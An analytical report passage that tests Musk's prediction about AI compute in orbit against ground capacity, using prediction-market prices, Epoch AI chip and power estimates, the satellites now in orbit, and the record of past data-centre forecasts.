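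Five years from the interview is 5 February 2031, but people often read such a forecast as running to the end of the year. At 50% growth, the ground stock would rise from 190 to 273 gigawatts between those dates. The prediction would then be right if it counted the 300 gigawatts launched in 2031, but wrong if it counted only the 252 that entered service.

The most natural reading compares the capacity that enters service in orbit during a year with the total capacity on the ground at the end of that year.

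### Questions already on the forecasting platforms

A real-money market on Polymarket, *AI data center in space by...?*, covers a much smaller event. It pays out if a spacecraft carrying at least 100 data-centre-grade AI chips reaches orbit by a given date. On 23 August 2026, its prices implied a 2% chance of this happening by the end of 2026 and a 25% chance by the end of 2027.

The 72-GPU Nvidia rack that Musk promised the next day would not meet the threshold of 100 unless the market's judges counted each GPU's two pieces of silicon separately, as Huang does. Musk could therefore keep his promise and the market could still resolve to "No". The rules also do not make clear whether the chips on several satellites can be added together. A satellite with 100 chips that failed on its first day in orbit would count as a "Yes", since the rules require only a successful launch. The market resolves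 according to "a consensus of credible reporting", but news stories about satellites often omit the number of chips.

These prices reflect little trading, about $35,000 across both dates by August. Orrery, a site that tracks prediction markets, showed the chance for the end of 2027 at 29% on 18 May, down 6.5 percentage points in a day. The market was only four days old, so the move may reflect only a few trades.

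Manifold uses play money and has questions closer to Musk's scale. The most carefully worded is *When will there be ≥10GW of data center capacity in space?* It counts the power that computing equipment and cooling draw, not the capacity of the solar panels, so it measures something closer to facility power than IT power. It also requires machine-learning work and 30 days of continuous operation, but it has no named source, and a strict reading of "continuous" would exclude satellites that pause in the Earth's shadow.

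On 25 March 2026 that question stood at 13% for the end of 2031 and 50% for the end of 2035. Its 3% chance of 10 gigawatts by the end of 2027 is far too high. Ten gigawatts would take about 57,000 satellites at 175 kilowatts each, Ehsan's figure for the first Starmind, and SpaceX plans to launch the first satellite in the last few months of 2027. Traders betting against it would have had to tie up play money for 21 months to gain about 3%, so few people have a reason to correct the price. Other small probabilities on Manifold are probably inflated in the same way.

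Manifold's *Will there be 1GW of orbital data center compute by EOY 2031?* has a smaller threshold and looser rules. On 9 May 2026 it stood at 80% for "No", 19% for "Yes" only if SpaceX is included, and about 2% for "Yes" without SpaceX. One trader asked whether Starlink, SpaceX's internet constellation, would count if its solar panels produced a gigawatt in total. The question's creator said no and added that "I know it when I see it" would work well enough, which is a poor rule for close cases. The creator also gave a useful test, under which a machine counts if its customers do not care where it is, apart from the price, and if it makes little use of data gathered in orbit.

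Together, the two Manifold prices imply that if computing in orbit reaches 1 gigawatt by the end of 2031, it has about a 60% chance of having reached 10 gigawatts by then. That seems too high for a tenfold increase, although the prices are six weeks apart. On 25 March, Manifold traders also gave a 35% chance to a working 100-megawatt data centre in space before 2031, but only 26% to SpaceX or xAI having one with 10,000 GPUs of at least H100 class by 2032, even though 10,000 GB300s need only about 21 megawatts of IT power. Those two prices are consistent only if traders thought another company might well build a data centre in space before SpaceX or xAI.

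Questions about orbital power in general can also count machines that do no AI work. Manifold's *Which space application will first use 1 MWe?* lists hosted data centres and cryptocurrency mining as separate options. In an undated snapshot, mining had a 35% probability and hosted data centres had 28%.

Metaculus collects forecasts rather than bets, and as of 14 June 2026, 17 forecasters had given an estimate of March 2037 for its question *When will a space-based data center first become operational?* The title sets no minimum size, and on a loose reading the event has already happened, because Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* reports that a Chinese constellation of 12 satellites has run one of Alibaba's language models in orbit. The 2037 estimate makes sense only if the forecasters had something much larger in mind, so it does not contradict Polymarket's 25% for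 2027.

| Platform | Event | Estimate | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | Spacecraft with 100 AI chips reaches orbit by end of 2027 | 25% | 23 August 2026 |
| Manifold | At least 1% of data-centre capacity is in space by end of 2028 | 5% | 25 March 2026 |
| Manifold | A working 100 MW data centre in space before 2031 | 35% | 25 March 2026 |
| Manifold | SpaceX or xAI has 10,000 H100-class GPUs in space by 2032 | 26% | 25 March 2026 |
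| Manifold | 1 GW in orbit by end of 2031 | 21% | 9 May 2026 |
| Manifold | 10 GW in space by end of 2031 | 13% | 25 March 2026 |
| Metaculus | First space-based data centre operates | March 2037 | 14 June 2026 |

None of these questions tests Musk's ratio. The closest is the one about 1% of data-centre capacity, but it covers all data centres, not only those for AI.

*ROCKETORBIT*, a contract on the regulated US exchange Kalshi, is a useful model for specifying sources. It lists the space agencies, companies and news outlets whose reports can settle whether a rocket reached orbit, and it excludes revisions made after the contract expires. Questions about computing capacity also need a ranking of sources, because two good-faith estimates of the world's AI chips can differ widely.

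### Four questions that cover the prediction

The questions below use gigawatts of IT power and the definition of installed capacity given earlier, with satellite power averaged over an orbit. They run to the end of 2031, the later of the two deadlines.

| Question | Main source | Fallback | If data are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orbital stock: how many gigawatts of IT power can AI accelerators in Earth orbit sustain on 31 December 2031? | Operators' annual reports and regulatory filings | Satellites in the US Space Force's public catalogue, times the maker's figure for average computing power, less 10% for failures | An operator with no published power figure counts as zero |
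| Orbital addition: how many gigawatts of IT power enter service in Earth orbit during 2031, including replacements? | The same reports and filings | The same calculation for satellites launched from October 2030 to September 2031 | The same rule |
| Ground stock: how many gigawatts of IT power can AI accelerators on the ground sustain on 31 December 2031? | Epoch AI's estimate for chips sold from October 2026 to September 2031, minus chips sent to orbit | SemiAnalysis's estimate of AI data-centre capacity | The question is void |
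| Ratio: is the orbital addition in 2031 larger than the ground stock on 31 December 2031? | The settled answers to the two previous questions | The highest and lowest published estimates of each | The question is void, unless all the estimates give the same answer |

Only evidence published by 30 June 2032 counts, which leaves time for annual reports to appear. Later revisions do not change the result. If the main source and the fallback differ by less than a factor of 1.5, the main source's figure is used. If they differ by more, the answer is the square root of their product, so estimates of 200 and 400 gigawatts would give 283. With this average, an estimate of double the true value and one of half the true value cancel out. The 10% deduction for failures is a guess, but it is set in advance to prevent a dispute when the question is settled.

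Most of the detail in the ground question serves to convert a count of chips sold into a count of chips in operation. Chips enter service about three months after they are sold and last about five years, so the sales count starts and ends three months early. If the source gives only facility power, that figure is divided by 1.3. Any chips the source identifies as waiting for electricity are also subtracted.

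Subtracting the chips in orbit could decide the result. Suppose the chips sold over those five years need 600 gigawatts, and SpaceX has sent 350 gigawatts' worth of them to space. That leaves 250 gigawatts on the ground, which an orbital addition of 300 gigawatts would exceed. Without the subtraction, the count of AI on Earth would include the satellites, so the target would be 600 gigawatts and the prediction would fail.

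Musk said "we", so the orbital addition needs a second figure for SpaceX alone. A stricter version of the ratio would cover the twelve months to 31 March 2031, the first quarter-end after the fifth anniversary of the interview. Calculating the ratio in H100e as well would give orbit credit for its newer chips.

### Thresholds that settle sooner

A question that settles in 2032 gives no feedback until then, and public statements about the years before it are often too vague to check. *Data centers in space* (Giella, 2026) reports that in a July television interview Musk promised a "large-scale deployment" by 2028. Karen Howard of the US Government Accountability Office told Giella that truly large-scale data centres in space, by which she meant ones that could replace large data centres on the ground, would come in the mid-2030s. Musk may have meant a few hundred satellites, so both could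 be right.

Numerical thresholds avoid this. Each threshold can have a separate question for every year from 2027 to 2031, all with the same wording: "Will AI accelerators in Earth orbit sustain at least [1 megawatt, 100 megawatts, 1 gigawatt or 100 gigawatts] of IT power, averaged over 30 days, by 31 December [year]?" The sources and dispute rule are the same as for the orbital stock. A question resolves to "Yes" as soon as the evidence appears, and to "No" if none has appeared by 30 June of the following year. Averaging over 30 days keeps Manifold's test of real operation without excluding satellites that pass through shadow.

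| Threshold | Satellites at 175 kW each | Date on a steady path to 100 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | 6 | End of 2027 |
| 100 MW | 571 | August 2029 |
| 1 GW | 5,700 | May 2030 |
| 100 GW | 571,000 | End of 2031 |

Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026) gives a lower figure of 150 kilowatts for the satellite design that SpaceX showed in June. At that power, the first megawatt takes seven satellites.

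The dates in the last column assume that orbital capacity reaches 1 megawatt at the end of 2027, which is optimistic, and then grows about 18-fold every year, the constant rate needed to reach 100 gigawatts by the end of 2031. New industries usually grow fastest when they are small, so a realistic path to 100 gigawatts would pass the middle thresholds earlier than the table shows. If orbital capacity were still below 100 megawatts at the end of 2029, Musk's figure for 2031 would be very unlikely, and forecasters would know this two years before the main questions closed.

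Even the last threshold is easier to meet than the prediction. Several years of launches could add up to 100 gigawatts, whereas Musk expected a few hundred gigawatts in a single year. Reaching 300 gigawatts would take about 1.7 million satellites at 175 kilowatts each, and SpaceX asked its regulator for permission for up to one million.

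## How much AI capacity is installed today

By the end of 2026, data centres on the ground will have roughly 33 to 42 million H100e in operation, with an IT power of 31 to 39 gigawatts. The computing hardware in orbit totals fewer than ten H100e and needs about as much power as a home charger for an electric car. Both figures are unofficial. The ground figure depends on a chain of estimates, most of them by Epoch AI, and the orbital figure is a sum over a handful of satellites.

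### From company accounts to chip counts

Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips a company has sold by splitting its AI chip revenue among its products, then dividing each product's share by an average price. AMD, Nvidia's largest direct competitor, is a good example because its case is simple enough to follow in full.

AMD reports revenue for its whole data-centre division, which sells ordinary processors as well as the Instinct line of AI chips, and rarely publishes the split. For 2024, it disclosed that Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion for the year and that sales of its main Instinct series passed $1 billion in the second quarter. You and colleagues use these figures to estimate the other quarters. For the third quarter, they attribute about 42% of the division's $3.55 billion to Instinct, or $1.5 billion. They divide that revenue among three chips using launch dates, known customers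 and executives' remarks, and take prices mainly from press reports and analysts. The table shows the result, from the quarterly data Epoch AI generated in January 2026.

| AMD chip, third quarter of 2024 | Revenue | Average price | Chips | H100e | Rated chip power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI300X | $1,181 million | $12,500 | 94,500 | 124,800 | 71 MW |
| MI300A | $292 million | $6,700 | 43,500 | 43,100 | 33 MW |
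| MI250X | $44 million | $10,000 | 4,400 | 900 | 2 MW |
| Total | $1,517 million | | 142,400 | 168,800 | 106 MW |

Price is the least certain input. Reported prices for the MI300X range from $10,000, for Microsoft, to $15,000. The same $1,181 million would buy 118,000 chips at the lower price and 79,000 at the higher one. The analysts therefore use a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a revenue, a product mix and a set of prices at random from plausible ranges, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. The median result is the estimate, and the middle 90% of results form the range, which for the MI300X that quarter is 75,000 to 119,000 chips.

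El Capitan, a US government supercomputer, provides a rough check on the model's estimate of AMD's sales. It contains 44,500 MI300A chips, most of which arrived in the second and third quarters of 2024. The model estimates sales of 54,000 for those two quarters, which is plausible if AMD had a few other buyers. El Capitan is mainly used to simulate nuclear weapons, so the world total for AI includes some machines that mostly do other work.

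Nvidia supplies far more computing capacity than AMD. It shipped 2.96 million H100e in the fourth quarter of 2025, about 65% of the total for the five largest designers, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*. The analysts use the same method for Nvidia as for AMD, and it can be tested against a statement by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He said that by October 2025 the company had sold 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, for $100 billion outside China. The analysts attribute $126 billion of Nvidia's revenue to Hopper. At $30,000 a chip, that is 4.2 million chips, close to Huang's number, but at the $25,000 a chip implied by his figures, it would be 5 million.

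Huang's statements also allow a quick estimate of the world total. Four million Hoppers equal about 4 million H100e, and 3 million Blackwell packages, at 2.3 to 2.5 H100e each, add about 7 million. If those 11 million were about two-thirds of everything sold, the world had bought roughly 17 million H100e by October 2025. This estimate is close to the full model's, but it depends on counting Huang's 6 million Blackwells as 3 million packages.

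Google does not sell most of its TPUs, so their number can't be estimated from sales revenue. But Google pays Broadcom to handle the physical design and order the chips from the factory, and Broadcom reports its AI revenue. That revenue was $12.2 billion in Broadcom's 2024 financial year, with 65 to 70% coming from custom chips. Subtracting the roughly $1 billion that came from Meta leaves $7 to 7.5 billion from Google. You et al. then estimate the price of each TPU by adding Broadcom's profit to the manufacturing cost. For example, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500 if Broadcom keeps 60% of the price. They estimate a price of about $12,000 for the TPU v7, the newest model in their data, but one research firm puts it at $8,000. If that firm is right, the same spending bought 50% more TPU v7s.

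Amazon and Huawei provide even less information. For Amazon's Trainium2, You and colleagues start with two data-centre campuses built for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi, which they estimate held about 1.3 million chips in January 2026. They judge that this is about half of all Trainium2s, partly because Amazon's revenue from renting out the chip rose 150% in the quarter after the campuses started up. That gives a total of 2.5 million chips (about 1.7 million H100e), with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million.

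For Huawei, You et al. combine other people's volume estimates, which differ widely. SemiAnalysis expected 653,000 of Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2025. The brokerage Bernstein expected 350,000, and the US Commerce Department estimated 200,000 for all Ascend chips together. You et al. give SemiAnalysis the most weight and arrive at 530,000 H100e for the year, with a 90% range of 450,000 to 620,000. This range seems too narrow, because Bernstein's volumes, converted at the same speeds, come to about 390,000, which falls below it. Huawei accounts for a small part of the world total but a large part of China's.

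### Data centres and power disclosures

Analysts can also estimate capacity from data center sites. Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to estimate where capacity is and when it arrived, which sales figures cannot show. For example, it dates the first 100,000 H100e at xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis to September 2024 and the second 100,000 to February 2025. But the sites on its list could hold anywhere from 30 to 79% of the world's capacity, so world totals scaled up from them could differ by a factor of 2.6. Estimating that share also requires a world total from another source, so this method is not an independent check on the sales figures. The two methods overlap even more for Amazon, because its chip count itself starts from the sites.

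Amazon's Indiana campus shows how chips can be bought well before they enter service. You et al. expected a million Trainium2s there by early January 2026, or about 670,000 H100e, but noted that nobody had confirmed that all of them were running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) later estimated the campus's capacity at around 500,000 H100e at the end of 2025. Amazon had very likely bought the chips for the site by then, but about a quarter of them may not have been in service.

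A third approach starts from the developers that use the chips. OpenAI reports that the data centres it rents had a power capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these into 103,000, 386,000 and about 1.7 million H100e by estimating which chips OpenAI had at each date. The power per H100e falls from about 1.9 kilowatts to 1.1 because newer chips do more computing per watt. The 1.9-kilowatt figure is unreliable, however, because the 0.2 gigawatts behind it is rounded to one digit. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported $16 billion of cloud spending in 2025 gives a similar amount of computing.

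Only OpenAI has published such a series. The best power figure for Anthropic, 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, comes from an internal memo by OpenAI, its main competitor. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory share hardware with their parent companies, so an estimate for either depends on guessing how the parent divides it. The 90% range for DeepMind is 1 million to 2.5 million H100e. The median estimates for the five largest American developers add up to 6.1 million H100e, well under half of the world total. The rest runs recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and much else, and its owners publish little about its power.

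### Chips sold and chips running

The headline figures for the same period range from 12 to 20 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave more than 15 million in January 2026, and by May Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025 was about 20 million. Most of that increase probably came from adding data for the last quarter of 2025, since the Nvidia results behind the January figure ended in October. The difference of about 5 million H100e does not measure hardware added between January and May.

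Both totals count chips sold. Epoch AI estimates how many were running by using sales figures from one or two quarters earlier. If chips take one quarter to enter service, about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, and if they take two, only 12 million were. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of the year it had cut this to weeks, which supports the shorter delay. But Nvidia can record a sale when a server manufacturer buys the chip, before a cloud company receives the finished machine, which could make the delay longer.

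Patel's estimate of 20 to 25 gigawatts in February 2026 was about twice the "over 10 GW" that Epoch AI had published a month earlier, because the Epoch AI figure leaves out servers, networks and cooling. Epoch AI's figure of 30 gigawatts includes them, but it counts every chip sold by the end of 2025, at 1.5 kilowatts per H100e. The chips already running in early February would have needed about 26 gigawatts if the delay between sale and operation was one quarter, and about 20 if it was two. Patel's estimate therefore fits the facility power of chips in operation. That estimate is equivalent to about 14 to 18 gigawatts of IT power.

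OpenAI's disclosures suggest that even this could be slightly high. At OpenAI's 1.1 kilowatts per H100e, the 16 million operating at the end of 2025 would need only 17 gigawatts of facility power, rather than 24. OpenAI's fleet is probably newer than the world average, which would explain part of the gap. Epoch AI's multiplier of 2.5 for every chip may explain some of the rest, because it assumes more cooling overhead than the largest cloud companies have. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, cites a projection of 21 gigawatts for 2025, in the middle of this range.

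Epoch AI has not published a new world total for late 2026, but its updates contain enough data to estimate one. According to Voronoi's figures, the five largest designers shipped 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that quarterly sales had been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, sales would be 5.7, 7.1 and 9 million H100e in the first three quarters of 2026, bringing the total sold by the end of September to about 42 million. If chips start running one quarter after they are sold, that total will be running at the end of December.

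Two other updates are consistent with this. Epoch AI reported in November that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, and 2.6 times 16 million is about 42 million. It also estimated that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter. That is about 22% of the 9 million projected here, almost exactly Google's share at the end of 2025. All of these figures come from the same sales database, though, so an error in it would affect them all.

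| World total on the ground | Sold by end of 2025 | Operating at end of 2025 | Operating at end of 2026, projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100e | 20 million | 12–16 million | 33–42 million |
| Rated chip power | 12 GW | 7–10 GW | 19–24 GW |
| IT power | 21 GW | 13–17 GW | 31–39 GW |
| Facility power | 30 GW | 18–24 GW | 43–54 GW |

The 2025 power figures use Epoch AI's multipliers. The 2026 figures treat the newly added chips as GB300s, at 0.85 kilowatts of IT power per H100e. The ranges reflect only the delay between sale and operation. The chip counts are also uncertain, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says most of its 90% intervals extend about 1.5-fold in each direction. Errors for different companies should partly cancel in the world total, but a mistake about Nvidia's prices would not, because Nvidia makes up so much of that total.

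### Owners and countries

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The table counts chips sold, so it includes some that were not yet running.

| Owner, end of 2025 | H100e | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25% |
| Microsoft | Just under 3.5 million | 17% |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 12% |
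| Meta | 2.3 million | 11% |
| Oracle | Just over 1 million | 5% |
| Everyone else | 5.8 million | 29% |

Google's own TPUs make up about three-quarters of its capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, while the other four rely mainly on Nvidia chips. The largest owners are often not the largest users. Anthropic and OpenAI own almost none of the hardware they use, and in 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100e, to Anthropic.

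Estimates by country are much less reliable, because companies report what they buy but seldom where they put it. Ownership is an imperfect guide to location, since American companies also run data centres in Europe, Asia and the Middle East. A 2025 study by Epoch AI and the power industry's research institute, EPRI, put AI capacity in the United States at around 5 gigawatts, according to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems. That looks too low beside the sales data. Even if US capacity grew by half during the rest of the year, the country would have had only 30 to 40% of the facility power operating worldwide. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts AI at "a few percent" of American electricity use by mid-2026. The country uses about 500 gigawatts on average, so 2 to 4% would be 10 to 20 gigawatts, which is easier to reconcile with the world total.

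Sales and production figures give a minimum estimate for China of about 1.1 million H100e, or about 5% of the chips sold worldwide. This includes about 300,000 from Nvidia's special models for the Chinese market through the end of 2024, perhaps 60,000 from Nvidia's sales there in spring 2025, and about 710,000 from Huawei's production in 2024 and 2025. China's true share is higher, because the estimate leaves out smuggled chips, chips that Chinese companies bought before the export controls, and chips from smaller Chinese makers. Among the AI supercomputers that researchers had catalogued by March 2025, China had about 15% of the performance and the United States about 75%. But the catalogue covered no more than a fifth of the world's total and probably missed many of the American cloud companies' machines.

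### What the official figures leave out

The International Energy Agency estimates that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of all electricity, which is an average of 47 gigawatts. Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* repeats this estimate, the best-known official figure. It includes the machines that store photographs, process payments and host websites, and it measures energy used over a year rather than capacity, so it cannot serve as an estimate of AI capacity. The US Energy Information Administration's regular electricity statistics are even less specific, because they include data centres in the commercial sector along with shops, offices and schools.

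These statistics are still useful as an upper limit. Data centres typically draw 60 to 80% of their capacity, so the AI facilities projected for the end of 2026, with a capacity of 43 to 54 gigawatts, would draw 26 to 43 gigawatts on average. That is most of what all the world's data centres used in 2024. Unless other computing has shrunk, total data-centre consumption must be rising far faster than the 12% a year that Brookings gives for the years since 2017. If the official totals for 2026 and 2027 do not rise that fast, many of the chips in the sales data are probably sitting unpowered in warehouses, as Musk expected. GPU rental prices rose about 30% in early 2026, but this does not show whether chips are sitting unpowered, since either strong demand or a shortage of powered sites would raise prices.

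### The hardware in orbit

Starcloud, an American start-up, launched its first satellite on 2 November 2025. Starcloud-1 weighs about 60 kilograms and carries one Nvidia H100, the first data-centre GPU of that class in orbit. The following month, the company said the satellite had run Gemma, a small language model from Google, and trained an even smaller one on the works of Shakespeare. Nvidia sells the H100 as a 700-watt module and as a slower 350-watt card, so the satellite has at most one H100e. It may have less by the definition used here, which averages power over an orbit, because running the chip at full speed all the time would be difficult on such a small satellite.

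China's Three-Body Computing Constellation has more capacity, spread over 12 satellites. The research institute Zhejiang Lab and the company ADA Space launched them together on 14 May 2025. They reported speeds of up to 744 trillion operations per second per satellite and 5 quadrillion for the whole group. Twelve satellites at 744 trillion would total 8.9 quadrillion, so either the satellites differ or the group figure is more conservative. If these are 8-bit operations without sparsity, which the operators did not specify, the constellation is equivalent to 2.5 to 4.5 H100e. No good public figure exists for the power its processors use. If they are about as efficient as Nvidia's Orin, a chip for robots and vehicles, they would need 1 to 4 kilowatts in total.

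The Canadian company Kepler Communications launched ten satellites on 11 January 2026 to relay data by laser. They carry about 40 Orin processors, on which customers can run their own software. Hewlett Packard Enterprise has operated Spaceborne Computer-2 on the International Space Station, where it arrived in February 2021 with an Nvidia T4, a small chip for inference. The count leaves out imaging satellites because their processors mostly sort the satellites' own pictures. Three-Body and Kepler are borderline for the same reason, but the count includes them in full to make the orbital total as generous as possible.

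| Hardware | Launch | Accelerators | H100e | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starcloud-1 | November 2025 | 1 Nvidia H100 | 0.8–1 | 0.35–0.7 kW |
| Three-Body, 12 satellites | May 2025 | Up to 744 trillion operations per second each | 2.5–4.5 | 1–4 kW, estimated |
| Kepler, 10 satellites | January 2026 | About 40 Nvidia Orin | Up to 2.8 | Up to 2.4 kW |
| Spaceborne Computer-2 | February 2021 | 1 Nvidia T4 | 0.07 | 0.07 kW |
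| Total | | | Up to 8.4 | Up to about 7 kW |

Anyone can check that these satellites reached orbit, because the US Space Force publishes a catalogue of the objects it tracks, with each one's launch date, orbit and any re-entry into the atmosphere. It is harder to tell whether a satellite still works. Changes in its orbit that drag cannot explain show that someone is steering it, and amateur radio operators can often pick up its signals, but neither shows whether the AI chip is running. For that, outsiders depend on the operator or its customers. A customer could send a new task during one pass and time the answer, although a dishonest operator could compute the answer on the ground. At the present scale nobody has much reason to cheat, and a dead H100 would change the orbital total by only one unit.

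AI capacity on the ground is between 4 and 5 million times the highest figure for orbit, measured in either H100e or IT power. If chips take one quarter to install, data centres will put about 26 million H100e into service during 2026, equivalent to adding everything in the table about every ten seconds.

Musk's comparison of one year's additions in orbit with the whole stock on the ground gives an even smaller ratio. Kepler's processors, the only 2026 launch in the table, equal about one part in 15 million of the ground stock. Other launches during the year may have added to this, and Starcloud had planned a larger successor. But even a satellite with 100 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs would add only about 250 H100e, bringing the year's additions in orbit to about one part in 170,000 of the capacity on the ground. In August, Polymarket's traders gave such a satellite a 2% chance of reaching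 orbit by the end of the year.

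## How past predictions of computing and launch capacity turned out

Hardly anyone counted the world's AI chips before 2020, so forecasts of AI capacity have almost no five-year track record. The closest long record is for data centre electricity use, which researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California have estimated and forecast since 2007. Forecasts of AI computing are newer and cover shorter periods, and most forecasts for rockets and satellite networks come from the companies that build them. The ratios below are the outcome divided by the forecast, so a ratio under 1 means the forecast was too high.

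### Electricity forecasts that were too high

At Congress's request, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) commissioned a study of data-centre electricity use. Brown, Masanet and colleagues (2007), in *Report to Congress on Server and Data Center Energy Efficiency*, estimated that US data centres used 61 terawatt-hours in 2006, or 1.5% of the country's electricity. They multiplied the number of servers, disk drives and network ports by the energy each used in a year, then roughly doubled the result to cover cooling and power conversion. If efficiency kept improving at its recent pace, they expected consumption to pass 100 terawatt-hours by 2011 and peak demand to rise from 7 to 12 gigawatts, which would require ten more power plants. They looked five years ahead because industry forecasts of server sales covered that period.

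Koomey (2011), who had worked on the EPA study, checked its 2007 forecast in *Growth in Data Center Electricity Use 2005 to 2010*. He calculated that the forecast implied about 108 terawatt-hours for 2010 and estimated that actual use was between 67 and 86, or 0.62 to 0.79 times the forecast. The error in growth was larger, with consumption rising by 20 to 53% from 2005 to 2010 instead of 93%.

Koomey found that the main cause of this miss was that there were fewer servers than forecast. Efficiency, which people often cite as the cause, explains only part of it. In early 2007 the market research firm IDC expected the United States to have 15.4 million ordinary servers by 2010, but the number turned out to be about 11.5 million. The 2008 financial crisis cut purchases, and companies also became more efficient by adopting virtualisation, software that lets one physical machine do the work of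 several. Cooling improved too, though Koomey thought this mattered less than the number of servers.

Efficiency better explains the following decade. *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet and colleagues, 2020) criticised simple analyses that had claimed rapid growth in data-centre energy use. It estimated that the world's data centres used 194 terawatt-hours in 2010 and 205 in 2018, an increase of only 6%. Koomey, a co-author, reports in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* that the number of "compute instances", or virtual machines, grew to 6.5 times its 2010 level over the same period. At constant energy per instance, consumption would have passed 1,200 terawatt-hours, so energy per instance must have fallen by about 20% a year. Servers used a quarter as much energy for the same work, and the number of physical servers rose by only 30%.

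AGCI's *March 2020 Research Review* (2020) contrasts this result with earlier estimates that extrapolated from past growth. Koomey calculated in 2011 that extrapolating the trends of 2000 to 2005 would have put the electricity use of data centres worldwide at 398 terawatt-hours in 2010, about twice the later estimate for that year.

### Electricity forecasts that missed AI

By 2016 the flat trend looked well established. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (2016) estimated that US data center electricity use had grown by about 4% between 2010 and 2014, to 70 terawatt-hours, and projected another 4% by 2020. Koomey's *Surprise!: US data center electricity use has been growing slowly for years* gives the 2020 forecast as about 73 terawatt-hours.

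In 2017, servers with GPUs became numerous enough to affect total data center electricity use. Shehabi, Smith and colleagues estimated in the *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* that US data centers used 76 terawatt-hours in 2018 and 176 in 2023. Their estimates for 2018 to 2020 are higher than all of the 2016 scenarios, which they acknowledged had missed the rise of AI.

The forecast greatly underestimated growth from 2014 to 2018, but its starting point was too high, which hid most of the error. A steady path to its figure of 73 terawatt-hours in 2020 gives about 72 in 2018, close to the estimated 76. However, the laboratory had since cut its estimate for 2014 from 70 to about 60, so growth over those four years was about 27%, compared with the 3% the forecast implied. For 2020, steady growth between the estimates for 2018 and 2023 would give about 106 terawatt-hours, or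 1.45 times the forecast. The true figure is probably somewhat lower because growth was accelerating.

The outcomes are also estimates, and the one for 2014 was revised. Shehabi and colleagues found that more servers had remained in small, lightly used server rooms than they had thought. They had also extrapolated the power of the largest servers over many years, to wattages far above those of any real machine.

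Their own forecast of 325 to 580 terawatt-hours for 2028 cannot be scored yet, but Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, put consumption in 2024 at 192 terawatt-hours, at the low end of the range forecast for that year. Reported GPU shipments for 2023 and 2024 had come down, and the team had revised its assumption about how much power inference servers draw. Even during the AI boom, a careful forecast of data center electricity use could start out slightly too high.

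The same update shows that forecasts of the number of AI chips shipped in 2030 fell by as much as half between editions of the market data, while forecasts of chip revenue rose. The analysts now expected manufacturers to sell fewer, more powerful and more expensive chips, so chip counts alone would have wrongly suggested that the boom was fading. IDC has since begun to forecast high-end GPUs in equivalents of Nvidia's B300, based on the amount of silicon they contain.

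Smith and colleagues consider chip forecasts especially uncertain beyond the six months to two years that product orders cover. In a talk on the earlier findings, *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith (2025) said forecasts based on chip orders and facilities under construction could extend three to four years, and called longer ones much more speculative. A forecast to 2031 extends beyond both limits.

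### Forecasts of AI computing

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the largest AI training cluster in 2026 would have about a million H100e and need about a gigawatt of power. That was roughly ten times the size of the largest clusters at the time. Epoch AI's estimates for late 2026 include 1.02 million H100e at OpenAI's site in Abilene and 1.25 gigawatts of IT power at Colossus 2. By these estimates, his prediction was about right. He also expected another tenfold increase by 2028 and another by 2030, which will be harder to achieve.

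*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, came with a forecast that the world's AI computing capacity would grow about 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. At that rate, capacity would be about 41 million H100e at the end of 2026. We estimated earlier that 33 to 42 million will be in operation by then, so capacity is on the forecast's schedule or slightly behind it.

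Forecasts of investment have been too low. Goldman Sachs found that, at the start of both 2024 and 2025, analysts expected the largest cloud companies to increase their capital spending by about 20% that year. Spending grew by more than 50% both times. Actual spending was therefore at least 1.25 times the forecast after only one year, even though these companies tell investors what they plan to spend. Some of the extra money paid for land or higher prices, so capacity may not have exceeded expectations by as much.

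Epoch AI concluded in a 2024 study of AI scaling that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be feasible by 2030, given limits on power, chips and data. The tables below omit this finding because 2030 has not arrived, and because a finding of feasibility would not be wrong if nobody did a run that large.

### Announced sites and what is running

OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced the Stargate project in January 2025, intending to invest $500 billion in American AI infrastructure over four years. That period ends in January 2029, so the total cannot be judged yet. Crusoe, the developer of the first site, in Abilene, said in March 2025 that it expected the site's full 1.2 gigawatts to be energised in mid-2026. Epoch AI's estimate for late 2026, a few months after that target, is 824 megawatts of IT power. At the typical ratio of 1.3 between facility and IT power, that is about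 1.1 gigawatts of facility power, or about 90% of the planned capacity.

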